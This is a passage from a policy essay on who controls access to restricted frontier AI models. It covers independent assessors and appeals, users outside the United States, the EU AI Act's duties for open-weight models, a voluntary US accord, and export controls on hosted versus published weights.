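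Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. The article proposes two changes:

- Federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would act as outside assessors. They don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.
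- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

Published criteria would let applicants see whether they qualified and make favouritism easier to detect. Under the first change, the proposed centres would be independent of OpenAI and Anthropic but not of the government, because they already work under Defense Department contracts. The government wants to use the models itself, and another presidential directive in June told national security agencies to make the most advanced ones broadly available to their own staff.

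Anyone who is refused access has few ways to challenge the decision. The executive order states that it creates no right enforceable against the government, and OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a refusal. An access programme for AI models could borrow the deadlines and independent appeals that Bloomfield and colleagues propose for pathogen data, since neither is specific to data.

Combs reports that at least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to the administration to protest against the June restrictions. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company as asking for one that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

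Leaving the decision to companies is also risky, because they may favour large customers or use safety rules to keep out competitors. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports a warning from Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat". Public criteria and independent appeals would help against these risks too, whether a company or an agency made the first decision.

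### Users outside the United States

Most of the leading hosted models come from American companies, so a US decision can cut off users elsewhere who have no vote in it. The Straits Times opinion article *AI has granted America vast new powers* says that 80% of Anthropic's consumer use is overseas. It argues that even a small gap between models matters in cybersecurity, because a newer model may find a flaw that the defender's older model missed. A restriction that keeps the newest model from foreign hospitals could therefore leave them less safe, even if it also slows foreign attackers.

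Governments have had to negotiate for access. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a repost of an Axios report, says that in July the European Commission already had GPT-5.5-Cyber and was seeking access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. An official from the United Arab Emirates wanted trusted countries to help set the rules instead of having them imposed. The US Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models but kept the power to withdraw access again.

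This uncertainty gives other countries a reason to use open weights. An open model may be several months behind, but its users can keep it if relations with Washington deteriorate, so a state that buys access to an American model may also want an open one in reserve. The more governments and companies rely on open models, the less a US restriction on hosted ones will achieve.

### What the law says about publishing weights

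The EU's AI Act doesn't ban open-weight release, but publishing a model's weights doesn't excuse its developer from the act's safety duties for models that pose systemic risk. The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report major incidents and protect the models from theft. The act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the act's timetable gave the European Commission power to fine developers from August 2026.

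A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. Özcan and colleagues note that it takes into account how hard it is to monitor open weights after release. It puts more emphasis on safeguards before publication, clear documentation and warnings to people who will build on the model. Özcan and colleagues still worried that closed models might face strict checks while equally capable open ones received little attention. The act also leaves developers to work out whom to admit to a trusted-access programme.

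US federal rules are looser. Executive Order 14409 doesn't require a licence to publish a model, and its framework is voluntary. In July, the Congressional Research Service described proposals to require testing before release, but these were only bills and drafts at the time.

In September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits. Baker Botts notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The audits may reveal whether a company's safeguards work, but the accord's four layers of controls don't cover who qualifies for restricted models. Moonshot,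 Z.ai and DeepSeek, which publish many of the strongest open-weight models, did not sign.

Export controls are the strongest tool the US government has used, and they work much better on hosted models than on published weights. Anthropic could obey the June order because it ran the servers. US export rules generally exclude software and information that anyone can freely obtain, so published weights are harder to control in law as well as in practice. A developer that keeps its model on a server to protect the public is therefore more exposed to government intervention than one that publishes the weights.
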